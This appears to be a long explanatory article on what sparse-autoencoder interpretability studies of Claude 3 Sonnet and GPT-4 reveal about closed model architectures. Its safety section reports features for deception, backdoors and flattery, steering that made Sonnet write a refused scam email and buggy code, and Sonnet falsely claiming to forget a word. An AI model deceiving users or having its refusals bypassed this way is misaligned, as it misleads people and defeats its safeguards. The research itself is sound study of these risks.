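# What interpretability studies of deployed language models reveal about closed architectures

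## What a closed architecture consists of and what an interpretability study must touch

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. A program picks one piece, appends it to the text, and repeats the step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, sell access to such networks over the internet. Neither company publishes the size of its commercial models or their layout, which engineers call the architecture. Engineers call a model closed when outsiders can neither download it nor look up its specification.

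Both companies also do interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's output from the intermediate numbers it computes. Most of this work used to be on small research models. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to the production version of Claude 3 Sonnet, the one customers were using at the time. OpenAI published *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) sixteen days later. To publish a study like these, a company has to describe some of the internals it otherwise keeps secret. How much it discloses depends on which parts of the network the method needs.

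### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A tokenizer first uses a fixed procedure to split text into tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the list of all the tokens a model can use. GPT-2 small is a convenient example because OpenAI released all its weights in 2019 and its full architecture is public. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

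For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table called the embedding. The vector's length is the model's width, usually written D or d_model, and is 768 in GPT-2 small. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. The number of layers is the model's depth, which is 12 in GPT-2 small. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so each token has one running total that passes through the whole stack. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layers can pass information to one another only through this stream, which makes it an obvious place to take measurements.

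A layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix converts the mixture into a vector to add to the residual stream. If the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", attention can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb.

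The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector, traditionally to four times its width. A simple nonlinear function then damps some of the resulting values, which researchers call neurons, and another matrix reduces the result to width D.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for each vocabulary entry. GPT-2 small computes 50,257 scores from a vector of 768 numbers. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

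The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while customers use the model. Activations are the values the model computes with those weights when it processes a text, so they change with every text.

### Counting the weights

Depth and width nearly determine the size of an ordinary transformer. A matrix that turns D numbers into D numbers has D² entries. Attention has four of them, hence 4D² weights. The MLP has one matrix from D to 4D and one from 4D back to D, hence 8D². Leaving out the embedding and some small terms, that gives:

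weights ≈ 12 × depth × D²

GPT-2 small has 12 × 768², or about 7.1 million, weights per layer, and 84.9 million across its 12 layers. The embedding table adds 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million, which brings the model to its usual quoted size of about 124 million.

The rule cannot recover a model's depth or width from a leaked total. A model with 3 layers and a width of 1,536 has the same 84.9 million weights as one with 12 layers and a width of 768. The rule also assumes standard proportions and a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds several MLPs and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Giving GPT-2 small eight MLPs per layer would raise its count outside the embedding from 85 million to about 481 million without changing its depth or width. Estimating a closed model's size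 from its width therefore also requires knowing its depth and the kind of layer it uses.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style" model that accepts images and text. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token, on public data and data licensed from third parties, and then refined it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's answers as the training signal. The report cites competition and safety as the reasons it "contains no further details about the architecture (including model size)", or about the hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

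OpenAI disclosed a few other facts about GPT-4 in passing, mostly about data. It mixed part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, into the pre-training data, and portions of the BIG-bench benchmark got in by accident. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model (after pre-training only) did as well on average as the RLHF version. OpenAI gave compute only as a ratio, with GPT-4's set to 1 on the published graph. It predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of prediction error, by fitting the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

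A year later, Anthropic published *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the model card for Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The card gives no parameter count, depth or width, but its account of the models and their training contains no comparable refusal. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI had on other matters. The card names hardware suppliers (Amazon and Google) and software frameworks (PyTorch, JAX and Triton). It lists the kinds of training data: public internet text as of August 2023, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, and data generated in-house, with none from Anthropic's own users. It also names the training stages, which are pre-training by word prediction, human feedback, and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against a written list of principles. On mechanism, it explains only that Claude produces text in order, from everything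 already in the conversation, and cannot go back to edit it. Two months later, the interpretability paper by Templeton and colleagues explicitly called Sonnet proprietary and left out its size.

Companies have not become more open about structure since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one set of weights under two levels of safeguards. It runs to more than 200 pages, but spends less than a page on training data and process, covering sources in general terms, the company's web crawler and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. It also has a section on "white-box analyses of model internals", so Anthropic reports on the internals of a model whose dimensions it withholds. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the preceding generation's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. When version 5.2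 was released in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards as they appear, found no meaningful differences in the training section (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) does give a price and a speed, up to 30% faster than version 5.1. The model's size can't be calculated from either, since both also depend on hardware, serving software and, for the price, the margin the company wants.

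OpenAI now discloses, if anything, less about structure than it did in 2023. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data and training only in a sentence on filtered, "diverse" datasets and a paragraph on teaching the model to reason by reinforcement learning. The word "Transformer" no longer appears there.

Data is the exception because the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to fill in a standard form about their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the highest range for every kind of material: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and of video. These ranges have no upper limit, so they give only minimum amounts. The summary also lists as sources Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), synthetic data from OpenAI's own GPT-5.4,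 GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and, subject to privacy settings, conversations from ChatGPT and Codex. According to the summary, OpenAI did not make GPT-6 Astra by adapting or further training an earlier model. The form has no field for depth, width or parameter count.

### Stated, derived, unknown

A company may have stated a detail of its closed model, as OpenAI did when it said that RLHF followed pre-training in GPT-4. If not, a reader may be able to derive the detail from published numbers, just as GPT-2 small's 85 million non-embedding parameters can be calculated from its depth of 12, its width of 768 and the fact that it is dense. Otherwise the detail is unknown, even if people confidently repeat a figure for it.

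Derivations go wrong when an assumption replaces a missing number. In the month GPT-4 appeared, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated its size from OpenAI's loss graph. The estimate assumes that GPT-4 followed the scaling laws Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, and that loss on program code is comparable with loss on ordinary language. The result is a model of about 17 trillion parameters, which by the same laws would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of training text, twenty times the largest dataset anyone had reported by then.

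That last figure might have been a sign that the calculation was unreliable. OpenAI had measured the loss on code from its internal codebase, so outsiders could not test a model of known size on the same code, and the compute axis had no units. Because neither axis could be tied to public data, the estimate depended entirely on its assumptions, and GPT-4's size remained unknown.

### Concepts as directions

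Someone with access to the model can record the residual stream halfway up the stack as a vector of D numbers for each token, but each number means very little on its own. Anthropic explained when it announced the Sonnet study that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. OpenAI adds that activations are dense, meaning that all of them are active on every input, although only a small fraction of concepts is relevant to any given passage.

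Two hypotheses connect these observations, and Templeton and colleagues build on both. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. For example, when a text concerns Paris, the activation contains a multiple of a "Paris" vector, and a larger multiple means the concept is more strongly present. The superposition hypothesis is that a network holds more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

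A model of width D can have at most D exactly perpendicular directions, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular, and their number grows with D. Two randomly chosen unit vectors overlap by roughly 1/√D, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. In GPT-2 small, this overlap is about 0.036, so a concept stored along one direction leaves a false trace of about 4% on another. This interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once.

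### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the superposition. Researchers train it on recorded activations of the model under study, whose own weights stay as they are. It has two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each of F features, where F is normally far larger than D:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The list of strengths is the sparse code, since nearly all its entries should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ, plus a constant vector b:

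x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The directions dᵢ form the dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the sum of two costs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink it almost to zero by making every strength tiny and every direction very long, without making anything sparser.

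A small example shows what this can and cannot recover. Suppose a model of width 2 has to store three concepts, say Paris, program code and irony. It places them 120 degrees apart, with Paris at (1, 0), code at (−0.5, 0.87) and irony at (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE's encoder and decoder both use these same three directions, and all offsets are zero.

| Concepts present | Activation x | Code (Paris, code, irony) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
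|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Program code | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 |
| Paris and program code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the SAE identifies it correctly, because the other two directions give negative dot products and ReLU sets them to zero. When two are present, it finds the right pair at half their strength, and no choice of encoder weights and offsets would get both the single concepts and all the pairs exactly right. When all three are present, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so the SAE reconstructs it perfectly even though its code is wrong about every concept. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found what the model represents. Interference in a real model has the same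 source but is far milder, because the model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The penalty weight λ makes codes understate concepts and omit weak ones. Suppose λ is 0.2 and Paris is the only concept present, at strength 1. A code of 1 has no error and a penalty of 0.2. A code of 0.9 has an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a lower total of 0.19, so training settles on 0.9. If Paris is present at a strength of 0.1 or less, the total is lowest at a code of zero, and the feature disappears. A higher λ makes codes shorter and more readable but loses more of the activation.

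The sparsity penalty can even change which features exist. Suppose Paris and program code often appear together. Representing them separately at full strength adds 0.4 to the penalty. A dictionary with room for a fourth direction, pointing along their sum, can represent the pair for 0.2, so training may well produce a "Paris and code" feature that results as much from the penalty as from the model. A count of features, even in the millions, therefore describes an SAE with a particular size and settings. It does not measure how many concepts the model has, let alone how wide the model is.

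### Why the owner usually does the study

Training and testing an SAE requires the model's weights, or a system that exposes the activations and accepts changes to them. To train an SAE, researchers run the model over a large body of text and save the residual stream at a chosen layer. To find out what the SAE lost, they replace the original activation with the reconstruction, let the remaining layers run, and check how much worse the predictions become. To test whether a feature does what its label suggests, they change its strength mid-computation and look at the output, a technique known as steering. A customer of a closed model can do none of this, because they can only send text and get text back, in some cases with scores for a few candidate tokens. Anthropic noted in its announcement that users of its models cannot manipulate features as its researchers did.

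Outsiders could in principle study a closed model under an agreement with its owner. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on transparency. In practice, outside researchers mostly turn to models with public weights, and OpenAI's own release also gave them more to work with for such a model. It published a full suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with code to run them, while for GPT-4 it published pages where readers can browse features and the texts that activate them.

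Each dictionary direction in an SAE file has exactly D entries, where D is the model's width, so anyone who opened the GPT-4 autoencoder could find GPT-4's width by counting them. Researchers must choose a layer and know the width before training an SAE, but the published paper need not include either. Templeton and colleagues give the exact number of features in their dictionaries, but they write the width of Claude 3 Sonnet as D and describe the layer they studied as "halfway through the model".

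## Sparse autoencoders on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 4 March 2024, eleven weeks before the study appeared. The model had already gone through post-training, though the researchers note that their method also works on the base model. They reposted the paper as a preprint in May 2026, still without giving the model's size.

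The researchers recorded activations from the residual stream at the middle layer. The residual stream has fewer values than an MLP layer, so an autoencoder for it takes less compute to train and run. They also suspect that large models often spread one concept over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. Because the residual stream is the sum of the outputs of earlier layers, it should combine most of the parts of such a concept. They chose the middle layer because earlier work had led them to expect abstract concepts there.

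### Three dictionaries

Training minimised the two-part loss given earlier, averaged over tokens, with the penalty weight λ set to 5. The sparsity penalty is called an L1 penalty because it grows with the sum of the feature strengths. How heavy a penalty of 5 is depends on the length of the activation vectors, so the researchers first multiplied all activations by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equals D, the model's width. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from the month before, this scaling is meant to make a given λ mean the same thing for models of different sizes.

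As in the earlier Paris example, the penalty makes the code for a feature that appears alone too low by half of λ, which is 2.5 here. If the feature's strength is below 2.5, the autoencoder drops it entirely. A typical activation has length √D, which is about 28 in a model as narrow as GPT-2 small. An error of 2.5 would be 9% of that length, and the share would be smaller in a wider model. Templeton and colleagues list this shrinkage among the method's weaknesses and believe it does significant harm.

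They trained dictionaries of three sizes. The last column below is the size minus the dead share.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The dictionaries therefore miss up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's middle layer. Three hundred active features is also a lot for the time. *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) gives 20 to 100 as the usual rule of thumb.

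It's hard to judge how much the missing variance matters to the model, because the Sonnet paper doesn't report how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction is fed back in. Anthropic did measure this for a four-layer research model. At a λ of 2, about 82 features were active per token and the reconstruction preserved 96% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. At a λ of 10, only 9 features were active and it preserved 84%.

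The share of dead features grew with dictionary size. The April notes report fewer than 1% at smaller sizes, whereas on Sonnet a dictionary 32 times as large had only about 11 times as many living features. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 used a remedy that left far fewer dead. In June 2024 Anthropic compared its L1-penalised autoencoders with two newer designs, Gated and TopK, and found both clearly better at keeping error low with few active features. The Sonnet dictionaries are therefore an early version of the technique. Some of the features counted as dead may simply be rare. The test sample had ten million tokens, and a feature that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in it.

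### Scaling laws for the autoencoder

For F features and activations of width D, the encoder has F × D weights and the decoder has as many. Even if Sonnet were only 768 wide, like GPT-2 small, the largest autoencoder would need 2 × 33,554,432 × 768 weights, or about 51.5 billion, to describe a single layer. That is some 400 times as many weights as GPT-2 small has. Anthropic's engineers wrote code to split the training over several accelerator cards.

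The full-size run took too much compute for the researchers to find good settings by trial and error. Instead, they trained many smaller autoencoders with different numbers of features and training steps, holding the other settings fixed, and found which combination gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. As compute increased, that lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best numbers of features and steps each rose as a power law.

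If the best number of features grows as Cᵃ and the best number of steps as Cᵇ, where C is compute, then a + b = 1, because compute is proportional to features times steps. Templeton and colleagues found that features should grow somewhat faster than steps, so a is above one half. With 100 times the compute, the dictionary should therefore be somewhat more than 10 times larger and trained for somewhat less than 10 times as many steps. The researchers used this analysis to set the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run. They also extrapolated the best learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, from its downward trend.

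Training used each activation only once, so these laws don't distinguish more training steps from more data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) uses separate variables for the number of distinct activations and the total number used in training, counting repeats.

These laws describe the autoencoder, and the paper omits the units from some plots, so the laws don't reveal Sonnet's size. They predict only the training loss. In the team's experience, a low loss went along with readable features, but the team calls the loss a proxy and has little confidence that it is the best one.

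### What the features respond to

The best-known feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language they show, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

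The researchers tested whether a feature affects Sonnet's output by steering, which means changing the feature's strength while the model runs. At every token, they split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed the feature's strength in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers. With the bridge feature held at ten times its highest observed strength, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours as a public demonstration called *Golden Gate Claude*.

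The label fits the weak activations less well. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored well, but the bridge feature's weaker activations occurred on text about other bridges and tourist sights. Burget reads the same charts as a reason to trust only activations above roughly 0.3 or 0.4, which are a small fraction of the total. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* contains the blunter complaint that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. That seems right as a warning about names, but it weakens the steering result less, since the strongest activations have the most influence on the output. The researchers also had no good way to measure how often a feature fails to activate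 on text it should match.

A feature in the smallest dictionary responds to errors in computer code. The researchers first saw it on a Python function in which someone had typed "rihgt" for the variable "right". It fires on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence about turning "rihgt" at the corner. It also fires on code errors that aren't misspellings, including division by zero, a text string passed where a function needs a number, and writing to an invalid memory address.

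Setting the feature to three times its maximum made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times the maximum made Sonnet give the output that the faulty code would have produced without the fault. When the researchers also added one more Python input prompt at the end, Sonnet rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They concede that this last result depends on the exact wording of the prompt.

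Another feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers. If a program defines "bar" as x + y, the feature is active where the program later calls "bar", but not if "bar" multiplies instead. The feature also fires on "bar" when "bar" only calls "foo" and "foo" adds. When Sonnet evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2, forcing the feature on made the model answer 3 instead of 2 and explain that the function returns a sum.

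The researchers checked whether they could have found such concepts in single neurons. They computed the correlation between a random subset of features in the smallest dictionary and every neuron in every earlier layer. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means it accounts for at most 9% of the feature's variation. They also had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict activations from those explanations. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. At least by these tests, Sonnet's middle layer holds many recognisable concepts that no single neuron represents.

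### Intermediate steps

Some features correspond to steps toward an answer. The researchers gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Reaching the answer, Sacramento, requires going from the player to his team or city, then to the state and its capital. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured how far Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

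A list of the most active features would not have included these features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by strength across the prompt and the California feature 97th. Across this prompt and a simpler one, a feature's strength correlated only 0.12 with the effect of switching it off. Attribution, a quick estimate that multiplies a feature's strength by the output's sensitivity to it, correlated about 0.81 with that effect. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team as a control, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

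Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. For other prompts, the important features mostly represented the input or the upcoming output, probably because the intermediate computation happened in layers before or after the one they recorded. A dictionary for one layer describes the computation only at that depth, so it can't show which layer or weights Sonnet used to work out "California".

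### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To learn why some concepts get their own feature and others don't, they chose 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). They gave Sonnet each name and had it describe what the five most active features respond to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept.

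Frequency mattered most. Names that are common in the training text nearly always had a feature, and rare ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living features. For the largest dictionary, with 12 million living features, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of living features made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

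By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion living features, some 83 times as many as Sonnet's largest dictionary had. If the autoencoder must see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow by the same factor, and compute by its square, about 7,000. Anthropic said in its announcement that finding a full set of features with the methods of the time would take far more compute than training Sonnet had. The researchers think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features even in the one layer they studied, and they have no estimate of the total.

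Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer an explanation of the pattern. If each concept is either present or absent and one feature captures it completely, a dictionary with N features lowers its loss most by covering the N most frequent concepts, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. But some concepts vary continuously and may occupy a curve or surface in activation space (a feature manifold). An autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering a common manifold with ever more specialised features, and may do that instead of learning rarer concepts. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way, and some of their artificial manifolds used up very few features.

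The Sonnet dictionaries show some subdivision. Where the smallest has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. The larger dictionaries also contain new features, such as a group for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. The subdivision is another reason not to read 12 million living features as 12 million concepts. A missing feature also does not prove that Sonnet lacks a concept, because other features could identify it in combination. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

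The frequency result also does not show whether a concept must be common in Sonnet's pre-training data or only in the autoencoder's training data, because the two closely resembled each other.

### Deception and other safety-relevant features

Anthropic did this work mainly for safety, and the researchers searched the dictionaries for concepts connected with harm. They found features for security holes in code, hidden backdoors, biological weapons, scam emails, flattery, secrecy, and people biding their time before a betrayal. Many of these features also change the model's output when amplified. With the security-hole feature set to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a program that copies text into a space one byte too small for it. With the scam feature set to ten times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a fraudulent request for a million dollars that it otherwise refused to write.

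Anthropic had trained Sonnet not to help with scams, but changing one direction in the middle layer was enough to make it write a scam email. Anthropic points out that steering adds no capabilities, so the ability to write such an email must have survived the training that normally suppresses it.

In a test of dishonesty, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet claimed it had, though a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

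Anthropic distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying, and doesn't claim to have caught Sonnet knowingly lying. Human writing contains many stories of betrayal, so any model trained on a large body of it would be expected to represent betrayal. A feature for deception may be active because Sonnet is processing a spy novel. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the flattery feature, which it says doesn't show that Sonnet is sycophantic, "merely that it could be." To infer behaviour from a feature, one would have to know when it is active in ordinary use and what the later layers do with it, and the study doesn't establish either.

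The same caution applies to what Sonnet represents about itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for robots, ghosts, entrapment and machines that become self-aware. The researchers note that a model might use a feature for emotions while explaining that it has none. A feature for dialogue and assistants was also active on many chat prompts. When the researchers set this feature to minus two times its maximum activation, Sonnet answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a person. They speculate that the feature is important to the assistant persona.

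If so, post-training may have built that persona partly out of something the base model had learned from dialogues in ordinary text. The study can't show how much post-training added, because the autoencoder's training data contained no chats in the format Sonnet uses with customers, and directions that matter only in such chats were unlikely to enter the dictionary.

### How reliable steering is

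Most of the steering results above are single examples. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported measurements on 29 features from the same model, all related to social bias or politics. The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 while Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed little between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range for every feature. If the factor has the same units as in the first study, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, at ten times the maximum, was well into the range where the model loses abilities.

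Within the safe range, steering often had the expected effect, but it also had unexpected ones. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased Sonnet's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration raised it by 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably predict its effect on the output. In a small comparison, ordinary changes to the prompt were about as precise as steering.

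This weakens the 2024 paper's argument that steering confirms the labels. In favour of the features, the paper had compared them with a simpler method, which computes directions from one or two example texts. The simpler method worked in only two of seven cases where steering with a feature worked. But the researchers had picked cases where the feature worked, and they acknowledge that the simpler method may do as well or better with more examples.

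### Whether the dictionary matches the model

The researchers say a basic limitation is that they lack a rigorous test of faithfulness. Nobody has a list of Sonnet's true concepts to check a dictionary against. In the April notes, Anthropic partially tested faithfulness on the four-layer model by doubling or removing individual features and comparing the damage with that from other disturbances. The model was more sensitive to the features than chance would predict. This suggests that the feature directions matter to its computation, but doesn't show that they are the units in which it computes.

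Later work gives more reason for doubt, because it shows that an autoencoder can explain more variance than the 65% reported for Sonnet and still miss most of the directions that make up the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained autoencoders to recover them. When the directions differed realistically in frequency, four recent designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth found 43%. None of the four was the L1-penalised kind used on Sonnet.

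They also trained autoencoders on two open-weight models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted editing, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Readable features and successful edits are also the main evidence for the Sonnet dictionaries. The same control would be useful on Sonnet, but only Anthropic could run it.

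I would be wrong to treat all the findings as equally exposed to this criticism.

A dictionary of features must be faithful to the model to list Sonnet's own concepts, but even an unfaithful one can show that certain information is present halfway through the model. Even an arbitrary feature can respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in both Greek text and photographs only if the activations carry information about the bridge.

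### What follows about Sonnet's structure

The bridge feature shows that text and images share at least some directions by the middle of the network, so image information must enter the residual stream in the first half of the model. The sharing is only partial, since images also activated a set of features unrelated to their content. The bridge feature ranked first for a photograph of the bridge only after the researchers filtered these out by comparing the photograph with an unrelated image, a picture of Taylor Swift. The study doesn't show how Sonnet turns a picture into vectors, or at which layer the two kinds of input start to share directions.

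The addition feature allows a similar inference about depth. Only attention moves information between tokens, so attention in the first half of the model must have carried the fact that "foo" adds to the place where the program calls "bar". Following one function into another probably takes at least two such transfers in sequence, which implies at least a few layers before the midpoint. That was already safe to assume for a commercial model. Burget assumes a depth of 100 to illustrate how much it would take to repeat the work for every layer, but this is not an estimate of Sonnet's depth.

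The paper's only direct statement about proportions is that the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so Sonnet's MLP layers have more than D neurons. The traditional ratio of MLP neurons to residual stream dimensions is four to one, but any ratio above one would fit. The statement would also be true of a mixture of experts, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet is a dense model.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 study of a one-layer model, Anthropic trained autoencoders on 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each, according to its article *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. If each number took up two bytes, each data point would hold about 500 numbers, which would be the length of the recorded vectors. A similar figure for Sonnet could have disclosed its width, but the article does not give one.

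## Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and its smaller relatives

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues give the full account of OpenAI's study in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), first released in June 2024 and revised for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features (the paper calls them latents) on GPT-4's residual stream. They also trained many smaller autoencoders on GPT-4, on a series of smaller models built the same way, and on GPT-2 small. The paper switches between these models, so it takes some care to tell which findings are about GPT-4.

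### Keeping the k strongest features

The L1 penalty that Anthropic used on Sonnet controls sparsity only indirectly. Researchers pick a penalty weight λ, train the autoencoder, and find out afterwards how many features are active on a typical token. The penalty also pushes every strength too low. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a rule called TopK, from a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey. It processes an activation x in three steps:

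1. Subtract a learned constant vector b from x and multiply by the encoder matrix, which gives one score per feature.
2. Keep the k highest scores and set all the others to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction, add up the results, and add b back.

In symbols:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training minimises only the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². It needs no sparsity penalty because the second step fixes the number of active features in advance.

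In the earlier example with a penalty weight of 0.2, the Paris feature came out as 0.9 when its true strength was 1, and as 0 when its true strength was 0.1. TopK with k = 1 would give the correct values, 1 and 0.1. But if a text concerns both Paris and program code, k = 1 drops one of them. The researchers list this as a weakness, since every token gets exactly k features regardless of how much there is to represent. They would rather fix only the average number of features per token.

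A later variant called BatchTopK does that. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, it explained 68.0% of the variance in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with an average of 32 active features. Plain TopK with k = 32 explained 68.1%, so at least in that test, its rigid rule did not make reconstruction worse.

To check that TopK avoids shrinkage, the OpenAI team froze each autoencoder's directions and its choice of active features, then searched for the strengths that minimised the error. These were higher on average than the encoder's own strengths in the L1-penalised autoencoders, but not in the TopK ones. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in error between the two kinds of autoencoder, so TopK must also lead to better directions or a better choice among them.

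The researchers choose the number k, and it doesn't measure how many concepts GPT-4 uses at once. In an experiment that appears only in the preprint of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with one value of k and tested it with others. The error kept falling until k was slightly above the training value, then rose substantially as they let in more features. The dictionary had adapted to the k used in training.

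### Keeping features alive

TopK makes dead features a serious problem. Only the k features kept in the second step affect the reconstruction, so a feature that is never among them gets no training signal and never changes. On GPT-2 small, up to 90% of the features in a dictionary of two million died when the team took no steps to prevent this.

They found two remedies. The first was to initialize the encoder as the decoder's transpose, so that each feature's encoder and decoder vectors start out pointing in the same random direction. A feature that responds to some part of the activation therefore begins by adding back something similar. The two vectors can diverge during training.

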